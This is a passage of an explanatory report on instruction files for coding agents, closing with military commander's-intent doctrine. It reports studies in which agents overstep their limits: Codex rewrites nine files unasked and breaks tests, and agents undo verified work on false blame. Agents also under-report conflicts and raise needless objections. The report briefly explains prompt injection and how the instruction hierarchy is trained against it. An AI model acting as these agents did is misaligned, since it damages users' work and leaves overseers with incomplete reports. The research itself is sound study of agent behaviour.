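Mao and colleagues tested a written rule, a few lines long, that required the agent to present new evidence it could check in the project folder before it rolled back, deleted or reversed any verified work. Across GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four harnesses, the rule reduced the share of damaging runs from 41.9 to 13.2 percent. A gate in the harness, which blocked destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed, did only slightly better, at 11.9 percent.

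The rule suited the test unusually well because every accusation was false and the folder never contained the evidence the rule required. An agent that followed the rule would almost always be right. Mao and colleagues didn't test justified accusations, where the same rule could keep an agent from undoing a real mistake.

A rule that required the agent to turn down the whole task had far less effect. Some open-source projects ban contributions written with AI, and *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined whether agents respect such bans. Its benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, contains 106 real problems from 49 projects. In each run, the agent was told to fix the problem, commit the change and write the text to accompany it. If the project banned AI contributions, the agent counted as compliant only if it declined and gave the ban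 as its reason.

The researchers ran some tasks with the project as they found it. In other runs, they added to AGENTS.md either a general reminder that the project had an AI policy or the wording of the rule itself. Those runs are the closest any of these studies came to testing whether an agent will challenge its user when a line in an instruction file tells it to. Separately, agents that had broken a rule received one message that named the rule and asked them to correct their submission. The table gives the number of compliant runs and includes the rule on disclosing AI use for comparison.

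| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI contributions | No help | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| | Reminder in AGENTS.md | 0 of 28 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| | Ban quoted in AGENTS.md | 0 of 27 | 0 of 29 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| | Feedback afterwards | 4 of 27 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Disclose the use of AI | No help | 7 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
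| | Rule quoted in AGENTS.md | 6 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

Three of the four agents never refused, even with the ban in their instruction file. Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that agents never refused under any condition, which is slightly too strong given GPT-5.5's four refusals and the withdrawals after feedback. The lack of refusals in unaided runs is less informative, because agents opened the relevant policy file in only 3.5 percent of those runs.

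Yang and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing instructions that extend an agent's work, such as adding a disclosure, from instructions that undo it. This fits the feedback runs, where the agent had to withdraw a finished contribution, but not the runs with the ban in AGENTS.md, where the agent received the ban at the start and had nothing to undo. Even when an instruction adds a step, putting it in a file doesn't always change what agents do. Quoting a rule that required certain checks before submission made almost no difference to whether agents ran them.

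A conflict with the user's request may be a better explanation. The user had asked for a fix, and by the convention of the AGENTS.md format, an explicit request takes precedence over the file. Writing the fix locally also doesn't submit it, and a human could still decide not to send it. An agent that wrote the fix and warned its user about the ban would have challenged the user in a useful way, but the scoring gives no credit for this. In Mao's tasks, by contrast, the accusation didn't specify a remedy, so an agent could follow the evidence rule without disobeying anyone.

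This would be a moderately good sign for the line in the payments file, because "Say so before acting" asks for an extra message and doesn't require the agent to refuse the job. The disclosure results suggest that agents often add such a message when a file tells them to, at least where the file also specifies what to write. But the agent in the payments service would first have to notice that something is wrong.

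### The price of too many objections

An agent that objects more often will also object to more sound requests. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 percent of a developer's requests contain a serious flaw, and that the agent objects to 80 percent of the flawed requests and 10 percent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it would object to 40 flawed ones and 95 sound ones, so about 70 percent of its objections would be needless. The developer might reasonably stop reading them. If the agent also waits for a reply each time, a needless objection during an unattended session can delay the work by hours.

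Research on clarifying questions gives some idea of how well agents judge when to interrupt. Vague requests differ from wrong ones, but in both cases the agent has to decide whether the user's answer is worth the delay. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed information from programming tasks. Interacting with the user improved agents' results on these vague tasks by up to 74 percent compared with working alone, but the models had difficulty telling the vague tasks from the complete ones.

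In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) improved that judgement by using one part of their system to look for missing information and another to write the code. On vague versions of SWE-bench Verified tasks, the system solved 69.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2 percent for a single agent with the same model. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones, so better results didn't require constant interruptions. However, this gain came from changing the whole system, and a sentence in an instruction file may not produce it.

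*CONTRA* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports less favourable results. In its tests, Edwards and Schuster's system and plain prompting both often missed necessary questions. Each method was allowed five questions per task and scored on how many necessary questions it asked and how many of its questions were necessary. A study of objections could also use this standard, which is fairer than counting only the flaws an agent catches.

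An agent that asks few questions can still ask useless ones. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a user asks for code to "organize" a list. Qwen2.5-Coder first asks about the structure of the items and how to handle their ID numbers, and takes three turns to ask the question that matters, which is how to sort them.

A developer can reduce the delay that objections cause by wording the instruction carefully. "Say so before acting" doesn't require the agent to wait for an answer. In an unattended session, the agent could record its objection, choose the version that does least harm if the objection is right, and continue. It would wait only before steps that are hard to reverse, such as deleting customer records. None of these studies compared instructions to object and continue with instructions to object and wait.

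### From a system instruction to a line in a file

The positive results in *XYEval* come from text in the system instruction. In Claude Code and Codex, a line in an instruction file has the same rank as the user request it is supposed to question. That equal rank could weaken the line, though in Eliav's experiment with rules on wording and layout, no placement was better for every model.

Each warning in *XYEval* was also a short paragraph written for the test at hand, whereas a line in an instruction file competes with many unrelated rules. The researchers repeated the instruction about insistent customers at every turn, while a harness normally loads the file once and again after compaction. They tested the warnings only on Gemini models, so the size of any benefit for Claude or GPT models is unknown.

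Some evidence suggests that text in project files can make an agent give in more readily. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, some of the false blame came from the project's own records. One project's instruction file included the claim that the agent tended to make permissions too strict and should restore service quickly. When blame came from such records, agents accepted it and damaged the work in 39.7 percent of runs, compared with 30.9 percent when a person asserted it. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. If a few lines in a file can make an agent more compliant, lines with the opposite message may be able to make it less so.

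None of these studies put a general line such as "If a request looks wrong, say so before acting" in an instruction file and counted how often the agent objected to flawed and to sound requests. None measured the effect of such a line late in a long session either. The tasks of Mao and colleagues had at most three exchanges with the user, and the ten-turn sessions of Jiang and colleagues did not include a standing instruction. The experiments on fading and compaction tracked formatting rules, prohibitions and limits on what an agent may do, so it is unknown whether a readiness to object lasts as long as those or fades sooner.

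## What do agents do when the file no longer fits the code?

Suppose a developer moves the card-charging code of the invented payments service from `src/charges/` to `src/billing/` and forgets to update the instruction file. The line about `src/charges/` is now a stale instruction, one that was once right but no longer matches the code. The harness still loads it into every session, so the agent has to choose between the file and what it finds in the project.

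Instruction files probably often fall out of date with the code. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an automatic checker on the instruction files of 356 repositories. In 23 percent of the repositories, it flagged references to code that may no longer exist. Large projects have this problem too. For 13 days after Supabase, a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React toolkit, one of its guidance files for agents still listed version 18.

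### When the file and the code follow different conventions

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one set of conventions and the existing code consistently used another. For example, the file might call for `print` while every module used Python's logging system. The agent had to add a feature, which required it to choose between the file's convention and the code's four or five times. The request described what the feature should do but didn't mention conventions.

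The experiment covered 16 kinds of choice, including how to store amounts of money and how to report errors. Each kind appeared in both directions. For example, in some projects the file called for logging and the code used `print`, and in others it was the reverse. A model's own preference for one convention therefore couldn't explain the overall result. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each attempted every project twice under two conditions, for a total of 320 runs. In one condition, the researchers added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file as a remedy.

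Without the remedy, the agents followed the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1 percent) and the code in 4.2 percent. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4 percent of its choices and Codex in 93.9 percent. The only exceptions were Claude Code's choices about money and configuration, where it followed the file less than half the time.

The agents differed more in what they told the user. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, though it still followed the file in 86.2 percent of the choices in those runs. In one reply, it listed existing modules that used logging and other conventions "which go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. Codex mentioned a conflict in only 2 of 80 runs.

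In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. When the researchers restored the project's original tests, the tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, Codex replaced a structure called `Column` with plain text constants, and the original tests could no longer import it. The program itself may still have worked, since Codex may have changed the tests to match the new code. But any other code that relied on `Column` would have broken, and the user had only asked for a new feature.

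However, following the file isn't obviously a mistake. The agents couldn't tell from the conventions themselves that the file was the outdated source. If the file specifies `print` and the code uses logging, the developer could just as well have recently decided to switch to `print`. Following the file and reporting the conflict is therefore defensible, and the developer can correct the file afterwards. Rewriting nine files without mentioning the conflict is much harder to defend.

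### Why agents follow the file

Xu and Wu attribute the result to the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the sources in the context window that developers train models to follow. The harness delivers the instruction file as part of a user message, but the existing code reaches the model only when the agent opens a file, as tool output, which ranks lowest.

The ranking is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. If an agent obeyed every instruction it read, an attacker could make it send its user's passwords to a stranger. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared models at the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed that models defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict.

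Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely, with system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. The definition starts with the set of all possible responses and goes through the sources in that order:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Here Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of responses that are still acceptable after applying the instructions from higher-ranked sources, and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies the instructions from source i. Suppose a user asks for a link-free summary of a web page, and the page contains the hidden instruction "include this link". No response can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the page's instruction.

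To train this behaviour, OpenAI had one model write lower-ranked messages designed to make another model break a higher-ranked instruction. A program checked each response, and training rewarded those that obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. Some tasks only looked like conflicts, so the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything. When human testers attacked the trained version of GPT-5-Mini, it followed the higher-ranked instruction 88.2 percent of the time, up from 63.8 percent before the training.

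It's plausible that such training makes agents favour instruction files over code, but Xu and Wu's experiment doesn't establish this. The hierarchy ranks conflicting instructions, and a line of code that calls a logger isn't an instruction under Guo's definition because it rules out no responses. Agents may follow the file simply because it is the only source of instructions about what to write. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by putting the same code in a user message, or the same stale line in tool output.

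In an earlier experiment, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had a written standard with agents that had only code showing the better of two conventions. Agents without the standard used the better convention in just 33 percent of decisions. Existing code therefore seems to be a weak guide even when no instruction outranks it.

OpenAI's rules also give code more authority than Xu and Wu's account suggests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives tool output no authority by default. But a user who asks for a new feature implicitly gives some authority to AGENTS files, README files and relevant code comments. The document also excludes instructions that the model suspects are mistaken. When an instruction found in tool output is doubtful, the model may proceed on a best guess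 but should "loudly call out the assumption and uncertainty in the final answer". That passage doesn't strictly cover AGENTS.md, because the harness delivers the file as a user message. Still, Claude Code's replies came much closer to this standard than those of OpenAI's agent.

### One sentence that ranks the sources

Xu and Wu's remedy is a sentence instructing the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when a project's documentation conflicts with that code, and to report each inconsistency in its final reply. The table compares the 80 runs of each agent with and without this sentence.

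| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex, without | Codex, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 | 80 | 2 | 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 | 80 | 63 | 80 |

Across both agents, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent, a far larger effect than most changes of wording or length have had in other experiments. The sentence worked even though it was in the user's personal file, which both harnesses place before the project's file. Under the AGENTS.md convention, the file closest to the work takes precedence. A rule about how to settle conflicts can apparently override a later, more specific rule.

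*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes building such rules into the prompt itself. Each instruction has a priority number, and if two instructions have the same number, the later one takes precedence. A developer could then rank two lines in the same file, which isn't possible when priority depends only on the type of message.

### When the code is the wrong guide

In all 40 of Xu and Wu's projects, the file was the outdated source. If the file had been right, the same behaviour would have counted as failure. Suppose a team decides to replace `print` with logging and records the decision in CLAUDE.md before changing the old modules. An agent with the sentence would probably keep writing `print` in new modules, adding to the code the team has to convert.

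The consequences can be more serious than untidy code. Mohammadi and colleagues created conflicts in which the written standard told agents to store money as whole cents, while the existing code divided it as floating-point numbers, which can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. Agents followed the document on every disputed decision in all 39 trials, and so wrote the safer code. Given Xu and Wu's sentence, they might well have copied the unsafe version. When the researchers swapped the two practices, so that the document called for the worse one, the agents still followed the document.

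Whether the sentence helps overall depends on *p*, the share of disagreements in which the file is the outdated source. If agents behave as they did in Xu and Wu's experiment whichever source is right, they choose correctly in about 0.90 × (1 − *p*) + 0.04 × *p* of cases without the sentence, and in at least 0.91 × *p* with it. These are equal when *p* is about one half, so the sentence helps above that point if both kinds of error are equally harmful. Nobody has measured *p*, and it probably varies a lot between projects. The harm varies too, since following an outdated rule about messages does less harm than ignoring a rule about money.

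Code also can't show everything its programmers intended. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a program that decides whether to allow an action by applying the first matching rule. The documentation says the program should instead choose rules by priority and let a ban override a permission of equal priority. An agent that trusted the code over the documentation could copy the first-match behaviour into a new function and allow actions that the ban should stop.

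The sentence also requires the agent to report every inconsistency, so a developer who reads the report can reverse a wrong choice. During a long unattended session, however, the agent may do a lot of work based on that choice before anyone reads the report.

### Commands and folders that no longer exist

A stale convention still produces working code, but a stale command or path usually fails when the agent tries it. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three lines with outdated commands or paths in the instruction files of real projects. The file for pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, gave a test command for a folder that had moved in July 2026. The file for aghub explained how to add a component in a folder that had also moved, and the file for cog, which packages machine-learning models, gave the wrong location for a piece of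 code. Developers had edited these files between 2 and 13 times since the code moved without correcting the lines.

The researchers introduced bugs into the projects and gave agents 22 tasks that involved fixing them. They varied only the instruction file, leaving the stale line in place, correcting it or deleting it. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 732 runs in Claude Code. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent used the old path.

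| Stale line | Left stale | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used a stale line when the task led them to it. Every pyflow task ended with running the tests, so nearly every agent tried the old command. None of the cog tasks required the file named in the stale line, and no agent looked for it. In aghub, both models almost always searched the old folder when the bug report was vague. When the report named the faulty function and its current module, Haiku searched the old folder in only 4 of 20 runs, but Sonnet still did in 12 of 20.

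The stale test command found no folder and ran no tests, but the harness recorded a success because the agents had shortened the output with another command. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check after the fix tested nothing. This never happened with the corrected command.

Agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. Sonnet used about 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale test command and 5.8 with the corrected one, but this difference is tentative because it was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference. Two extra calls matter little for one bug, but every later session that runs into the stale line may repeat them.

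Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 later reached the right tests or folder, typically within two calls and mostly by searching the project. Only 21 of the 133 final reports mentioned that the file no longer matched the code. Sonnet reported the missing test folder in 17 of the 20 runs where the bug report named the function. In those 20 runs, it usually ran into the problem while checking its fix. It never reported the missing folder in the 20 runs with a vague bug report, where it ran into the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug.

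No agent repaired the instruction file in any of the 732 runs, and none suggested correcting the stale line. The task was only to fix a bug, so it was reasonable to leave the file alone. Haiku sometimes noted other outdated passages and said it had left them because they weren't part of the bug. But an agent that has just worked around a stale line is well placed to tell the developer, who can't correct the line without knowing it is wrong.

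Correcting the stale line worked better than deleting it. With the pyflow command deleted from the file, Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests, which took as many calls as starting from the stale command. In aghub, agents sometimes guessed the old folder from the layout of the code even after the line was deleted. Deletion seems to help more when the stale line states a convention. In the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents wrote the better form in 100 percent of decisions with a correct standard, 33 percent with none and 0 percent with a wrong one.

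Developers can find many stale paths automatically. Anthropic's `/doctor prompt-audit` command has Claude look for references to missing files and commands and propose edits. A script can check whether a folder exists, but not whether a team has abandoned `print` or is about to adopt it. These studies also cover few cases. Mehtiyev and colleagues tested three lines and two models from one company, so their rates may not hold elsewhere.

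### Rules about actions and rules about sources

The instruction "Use `print` for progress messages" can become wrong as soon as the project changes, because it names a specific action. Xu and Wu's sentence instead directs the agent to where it can find the current answer, so it still applies without an edit if the team later replaces its logging system. It settled all 16 kinds of conflict, though it mentions none of them.

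The general warning in *XYEval* to evaluate suggestions critically didn't name a particular action either, but it worked much less reliably. One likely reason is that the agent has to judge whether a suggestion is wrong, whereas with the precedence sentence it only has to notice that two sources differ, because the author has already decided which to trust. That makes the precedence sentence easier to follow, but the agent will follow the wrong source whenever the author's decision doesn't suit the case.

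The agents in the study of stale paths had no such rule, yet they nearly always found the right tests or folder. When `pytest tests/ifds` failed, they could work out that they were meant to run those tests, wherever they were. Following a stale convention causes no such failure. A `print` statement still works after the team has switched to logging, so the agent sees no error that would make it reconsider. Agents therefore seem able to work out the purpose of an outdated instruction when following it literally blocks the task, but they rarely depart from it otherwise.

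A more careful rule of precedence would depend on what each line is for. Xu and Wu make a similar distinction between descriptions of the code, which an agent can check, and rules that it should follow. In the payments file, the location of the charging code is a description, so the project itself should settle any disagreement. The rule to run `make test` combines a duty with a command. If someone renames the command, the agent should find the new one and still run the tests. Code that charges a customer twice doesn't show that "never charge a customer twice" is out of date, because the code is what needs correcting. A developer could write:

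```
Where this file describes the code and the code differs, trust the code.
Where it states a purpose or a prohibition, follow the file.
Report every conflict you find.
```

This wording is untested, and it returns some of the judgement to the agent. The agent would have to work out whether "Use `print` for progress messages" describes the code or is a decision to change it.

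## What does military doctrine put in a short statement of intent?

For more than a century, armies have written instructions that leave this kind of judgement to the people who carry them out. The best known is the commander's intent. It is part of mission command, a style of command in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how.

### Orders that events overtake

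By the time a unit carries out an order, the enemy may have moved, a road may have become impassable, and the radio may have stopped working. According to the U.S. Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), no one in a battle knows enough to make every important decision or could keep up with them all. The subordinate on the spot often understands the situation better than the commander.

One of the Army's examples is the American parachute landing in Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots blew the 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones, so orders tied to those places were of little use. Their purpose, to form a buffer ahead of the army landing by sea, still applied. Wherever they were, small groups cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and ambushed enemy troops, and the highest German estimates of their number were ten times the true figure. Because the Army chose a success,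 the example illustrates the idea but doesn't show how often scattered troops act usefully.

*Comprehension or Confusion* (Coleman, 1991) cites the historian Martin van Creveld's argument that delegating decisions moves uncertainty to different ranks rather than removing it. A commander who decides everything has to wait for reports from the field, while one who delegates can't be sure what subordinates will do. The statement of intent is meant to keep their actions within limits.

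### From Prussia to the US Army

Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought no plan was certain "beyond the first encounter with the main enemy force". According to Coleman, railways let him spread his troops too widely to direct them all himself. He gave his commanders a main objective and their own missions, and left the tactics to them. This approach became known as *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics, and the German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888.

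Officers sometimes had a duty to disobey. In *Mission Command*, the Canadian defence scientist Stewart (2009) repeats a story about a Prussian major who made a tactical error because of a superior's order. The major explained that he had learned to treat such orders as the king's own. Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major because he believed the major "would know when not to obey his orders".

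American officers studied the Prussian army after its victories between 1864 and 1871. Patterson's *Commander's Intent* (1995) credits the officer Eben Swift with introducing the idea to the US Army. In 1905 the Army published its first formal doctrine, the Field Service Regulations. The second paragraph of its standard order was titled "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". The regulations advised commanders to "lay stress upon the object to be attained, and leave open the means" when the situation might change before an order arrived.

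At first, commanders didn't share their wider intentions with everyone. The Germans worried that knowing too much might distract subordinates or harm morale. Swift wrote in 1906 that only the staff needed to know what the commander intended to do later. Today the US Army wants the intent to be easy for soldiers two levels below the commander to remember.

The idea returned to prominence in 1982 with a new edition of FM 100-5, the Army's main manual on operations. The manual adapted the German approach in the expectation that future battles would be too chaotic for central control. According to *Tactics 101* (Baillergeon and Sutherland, 2008), the 1986 edition was the first to discuss "commander's intent" specifically, and the 1993 edition was the first to discuss it separately.

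Officers kept arguing about what "commander's intent" meant. In 1991 Coleman found the manuals inconsistent, and four years later Patterson still found no standard definition. In *Initiative and Intent* (1997), Ryan traces part of the confusion to the similar words "intent" and "intentions", which writers of doctrine had used interchangeably since 1905. A commander's intent is the broad aim of an operation, while the intentions are the plan for achieving it. The difference matters because a subordinate whose plan has failed still needs to know the aim.

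### What the manuals ask for

The US Army's 2019 manual lets commanders choose the format. A statement may include the purpose of the operation, the key tasks (what the force as a whole must do) and the end state (the conditions the commander wants when the operation ends). The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* (2001) quotes the Marine Corps definition, in which the statement expresses the purpose and may add a method and an end state.

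The UK Ministry of Defence (2022) says mission command depends on commanders expressing their intent clearly and subordinates having freedom to act. The Centre for Army Leadership's *Leadership and Mission Command Conference* (2024) adds trust and mutual understanding as principles. Captain Andy Wiltshire's *Intent Statements* (Wavell Room, 2021) describes the 2017 field manual that contains the British Army's advice on writing a statement of intent.

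| Force | Elements of the statement | Advice on length and language |
|---|---|---|
| US Army (2019) | Purpose, key tasks, end state | A brief paragraph at most |
| US Marine Corps (as of 2001) | Purpose, with method and end state optional | Clear and concise, in precise military terms |
| British Army (2017) | Overall outcome; objectives and effects, grouped by time or place; what success looks like and what follows | Language that the recipients will understand, even if they are foreign or civilian |

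The Marine Corps Association gives a complete 55-word example of a statement of intent for a fictional war. The purpose is "Restore the Blueland border." The method is to move through gaps in the enemy's line and attack two armoured brigades and two artillery regiments. The intended result is that the enemy group is defeated and the Marines are on the border, ready to continue into enemy territory if ordered. If the brigades withdraw before the attack, the method no longer has a target, but the Marines still know from the purpose that they should advance to the border.

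Real statements are often much longer. Gary Klein, who studies decision-making, collected 97 that ranged from 21 to 484 words, and the Marine Corps Association mentions some that run to several pages. Wiltshire complains that British statements tend to read like to-do lists full of jargon and acronyms, and suggests checking whether a lance corporal, one of the most junior ranks, can understand them.

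Manuals and commentators also advise the commander to write the statement personally. Field Marshal William Slim, who led British forces in Burma in the Second World War, left the rest of his orders to his staff but always drafted the intention himself. It was usually the shortest paragraph of the order, and he considered it the most important. The US Army recommends delivering the statement in person where possible, so that subordinates can ask about what is unclear.

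### Klein's seven components

In the early 1990s, Klein and colleagues examined 35 intent statements from brigade and battalion exercises at the US Army's National Training Center. With the help of seven experienced officers, they identified seven kinds of information such a statement can contain. The table lists them with an invented example in which a company has to capture a bridge.

| Component | What the company commander might write |
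|---|---|
| Purpose of the mission (higher-level goals) | The division needs to get its supply trucks across the river by Friday. |
| Objective (an image of the desired outcome) | By dawn we hold the bridge, and loaded trucks can use it. |
| Plan sequence | One platoon crosses upstream by boat, then the other two attack from this side. |
| Rationale for the plan | If we attack from one side only, the defenders will have time to blow up the bridge. |
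| Key decisions | At midnight I will decide whether the river is calm enough for the boats. |
| Anti-goals | We don't want to capture a bridge too damaged to use. |
| Constraints and considerations | No artillery, because families live next to the bridge. |

An anti-goal is an outcome to avoid, such as charging a customer twice in the payments file. It differs from a constraint, which limits the means. The ban on artillery rules out one weapon, whereas the anti-goal about the bridge applies to explosives, fire and anything else that might destroy it.

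Suppose the defenders blow up the bridge before the company arrives, but a platoon finds a nearby ford shallow enough for trucks. The objective is now impossible, and the plan and its rationale no longer apply. The platoon leader needs to know the purpose to see that the ford is worth capturing.

Klein then split the 35 statements into short passages of one idea each and assigned every passage to a component. The commanders had mostly written what Ryan calls intentions rather than intent. Thirty-four statements described the desired outcome, but only 8 gave the higher-level purpose, and even fewer included an anti-goal. More than a third of the content was about the plan, which another part of the order already explained.

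The missing purpose is surprising because US Army practice expected commanders to understand the plans of the two levels above them. Klein suspects this may have happened because the exercises didn't simulate a division or corps above the units taking part, so commanders may have had little higher purpose to pass on. The count covers statements written in training, and these officers may have written differently in war.

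### What officers say they want

Stewart compares Klein's results with two surveys. In the first, the Australian researcher P. J. Murphy asked 76 army officers at an experiment in 2000 to rate each component's importance, from very low to critical. Murphy split Klein's second component into the objective and the image of the outcome. In the second, published in 2003, Molloy and colleagues asked 103 British military personnel, nearly all from the army, to name the information an intent statement should contain and to rate its importance.

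The table ranks the components. For the American statements, Stewart ranked them by how many statements included each one. Klein didn't claim that the most frequent components were the most important.

| Component | American statements | Australian ratings | British ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Image of the desired outcome | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Purpose of the mission | 7 | 3 | 4 |
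| Plan sequence | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Rationale for the plan | 4 | 7 | – |
| Constraints and considerations | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Key decisions | 6 | 5 | – |
| Anti-goals | 8 | 8 | – |

A dash means the British respondents named no matching category. Some British ranks are missing because these respondents also named three categories, including timings, that the other studies lacked.

All three studies put the objective and the desired outcome at the top. They differ mainly on the purpose of the mission, which ranked third for the Australians, fourth for the British, and second to last in the American statements. Stewart also concludes that the British and Australians gave relatively little importance to the details of the plan. His table doesn't support this well, since the British ranked the plan third, above the purpose.

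The difference over purpose may not be national either. Klein studied what officers wrote, while the surveys recorded what officers thought they should write. Australian and British officers may also leave out the purpose when they draft real orders, and Wiltshire's complaint suggests that British practice, at least, falls short of British doctrine. Stewart acknowledges the problem and recommends repeating Klein's analysis with Australian and British orders.

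In a smaller survey in 2003, A. D. Firth put the same question to 30 British and 30 American officers, asking whether the task, its purpose or the higher commander's intent was most important to them. Over 80 percent of the British chose the intent and none chose the task. Among the Americans, 40 percent chose the intent, and the rest divided about equally between the task and the purpose. This is better evidence of a national difference in attitude, though the two groups may have understood "intent" differently.

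Anti-goals may still be useful despite their low rank. In most operations, subordinates already know many of the outcomes to avoid, so a commander has little reason to list them.

### Explicit and implicit intent

The Canadian researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann divide a commander's intent into explicit intent, which the commander states, and implicit intent, the expectations that the commander leaves unsaid and assumes subordinates share. They compare intent to an iceberg. The explicit part is the small tip above the water, and below it are the personal, military and cultural expectations that subordinates use to interpret what the commander says.

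A trained company ordered to capture a bridge will post guards afterwards, treat the wounded and leave villagers' property alone without being told to. The US Army advises commanders not to repeat in their orders what standing procedures or common knowledge already cover. A one-paragraph statement of intent can guide a complicated operation only because soldiers have already learned most of what they need in training.

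A famous American example is a letter Ulysses S. Grant sent to William T. Sherman in April 1864, during the Civil War. Grant asked Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph E. Johnston, advance as far as he could into enemy territory and damage the enemy's war resources. He left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way" but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied that he would also keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. That point isn't in the part of Grant's letter that the Army quotes, but Sherman had worked it out from Grant's wish to have all the armies act together.

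Ryan cites the military historian S. L. A. Marshall, who observed that armies in a full-scale war replace people too often to drill the same habits into everyone. Commanders then share less implicit intent with their troops and have to put more of their intent into words.

The same dependence may explain why the Marine Corps Association recommends precise military terms while the British manual requires language that outsiders can follow. A term such as "defeat" saves words among people who have learned the same definition, but a commander has to explain it to a foreign ally or a civilian official.

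### A boundary or a single solution

Subordinates also need to know how closely their solution must match the commander's. According to Stewart, the researchers David Alberts and Richard Hayes distinguish two approaches. In "problem bounding", the commander's directive sets limits, and subordinates may choose any solution within them. In "problem solving", the directive gives more guidance on how to reach the objective, and subordinates should arrive at roughly the solution the commander expects. Alberts and Hayes associate problem bounding with the British and problem solving with the US Army, and estimate that problem-solving directives are often three times as detailed.

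McCann and Pigeau's account of intent fits the first approach. They start with all possible solutions to a military problem and exclude those that are illegal, unethical or unprofessional. The commander's intent rules out more, but still leaves several. In the bridge example, suppose the river is too high for boats. One captain attacks from the near side alone, and another captures the ford. If the trucks can cross by Friday, both captains have acted within the commander's intent. Under the other approach, only the captain who did what the commander would have done has acted correctly.

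When subordinates choose what their commander would have chosen, neighbouring units can predict their actions and coordinate with them, while subordinates who choose freely can use opportunities that the commander never thought of. Stewart considers neither approach superior, and he calls his evidence for the national difference inconclusive. Part of that evidence comes from an experiment by Lawrence Shattuck, in which American commanders judged whether their subordinates' decisions matched their own.

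US doctrine has contained both ideas. In a passage that Coleman quoted in 1991, commanders were to act decisively, confident of "doing what their superior commander would order done were he present", which suggests a single solution. In the 2019 manual, the intent describes the boundaries within which subordinates may use their initiative, and understanding the outcome matters more than agreeing on how to achieve it. As written, this is much closer to what Alberts and Hayes consider the British approach.

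The US Army also specifies when subordinates should depart from the plan. They follow their orders until the orders no longer suit the situation, then consider whether a change would serve the higher commander's intent and whether its benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation. If there is time, they contact the commander and recommend a course of action. If there isn't time or they can't reach the commander, they must act within the intent and report as soon as they can.

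### When detailed orders work better

Mission command doesn't suit every operation. According to the US Army, commanders need tighter control when several units must act at exactly the right time, as in a helicopter assault or a river crossing under fire. A pursuit requires less coordination and gives subordinates more room for initiative. The right amount of control can also change within one operation. A helicopter assault needs precise timing during the flight and landing, but less detailed direction for the ground movement afterwards.

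Commanders also have to consider whether their people can work this way. In *Command Intent* (Stouffer and Farley, 2008), the Canadian colonel Bernd Horn writes that inexperienced subordinates and some coalition forces may lack the training. Stewart quotes a general, interviewed by British researchers, who warned that using mission command with people who don't understand it is likely to cause "chaos". He said coalitions generally end up with detailed orders for this reason.

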